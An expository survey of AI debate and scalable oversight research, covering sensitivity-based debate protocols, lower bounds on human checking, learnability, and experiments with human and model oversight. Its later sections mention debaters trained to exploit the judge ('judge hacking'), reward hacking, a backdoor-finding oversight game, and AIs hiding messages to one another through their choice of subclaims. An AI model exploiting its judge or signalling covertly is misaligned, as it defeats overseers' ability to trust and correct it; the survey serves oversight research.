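*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in them, and she loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on the structure of the argument, and they repeat the process with it.

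If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the drug, but most of the papers actually don't, then at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong. Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of these, even if he can't tell a good paper from a bad one. If Alice defends the bad paper with another argument of the same kind, he again has at least a one in four chance of picking a false part. After five levels, his chance of having followed the falsehood all the way down to something a person can judge is at least

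1 / 4⁵ = 1 / 1,024

About 3,100 such debates would catch Alice at least 95% of the time. Checking all 99 subclaims at every level would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. With the earlier method, Bob's best reply could depend on Alice's strategy in a complicated way.

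Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts. For a tree with five levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each step, any checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 922 verdicts. With a sensitivity of 50, it needs more than 280 million. Within this theory, people can oversee a whole argument by checking a few of its parts only if no small group of parts can overturn the conclusion. Similar limits in other areas of computer science disappear when a checker can look inside the process that gives the verdicts. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work here, since it would mean something like reading the code for human judgment, but there may be another way to relax the assumption.

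### From theorems to trained models

The theorems show which strategies win, but not whether training will produce them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that early work assumed the AI could already solve the problem, and argues that the theory should be about learning. If Alice hasn't learned to solve the subclaims, she can't benefit from an honest argument, however stable it is.

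Experiments so far are encouraging when the gap in skill between the overseer and the system is modest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, including debate and a game about finding hidden backdoors in code. For a given gap in skill, debate succeeded most often, but success in all four games declined as the overseen system became stronger. Training can also teach debaters to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites a research update that reports both more accurate answers and "judge hacking".

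Another approach is to have people check the checking. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave school mathematics questions to 32 graduates. When they answered alone, they were right 66% of the time. Those who compared two people's answers were right 83% of the time, and those who compared two such comparisons, 91%. One more level raised this to 94%. A vote among separate answers that took about as much total effort reached 86%, so the gain did not come from extra effort alone.

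The results were less clear when people oversaw an AI on harder questions. With a large version of the Qwen model, their accuracy rose from 44% alone to 69% and 70% at the first two levels of oversight, then fell to 66% at the third. The fall is small, but it does not support the hope that adding levels will keep making oversight easier. The model scored between 62% and 64%, only moderately better than people working alone, and every question had a known answer.

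Even perfect debaters would inherit the judges' mistakes. A debate is a quick way to find out what a huge tree of human judgments would conclude, and the tree may be wrong. If people tend to reject gloomy claims, for example, an honest debate about whether a reactor is safe may reach the same biased conclusion they would have reached without it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard such systematic errors as an open problem. They also want protocols that stop debaters from hiding information in their choice of subclaims. An AI that can divide a true claim in thousands of acceptable ways could send another AI a message through the division it picks, even if every subclaim a judge checks is true.
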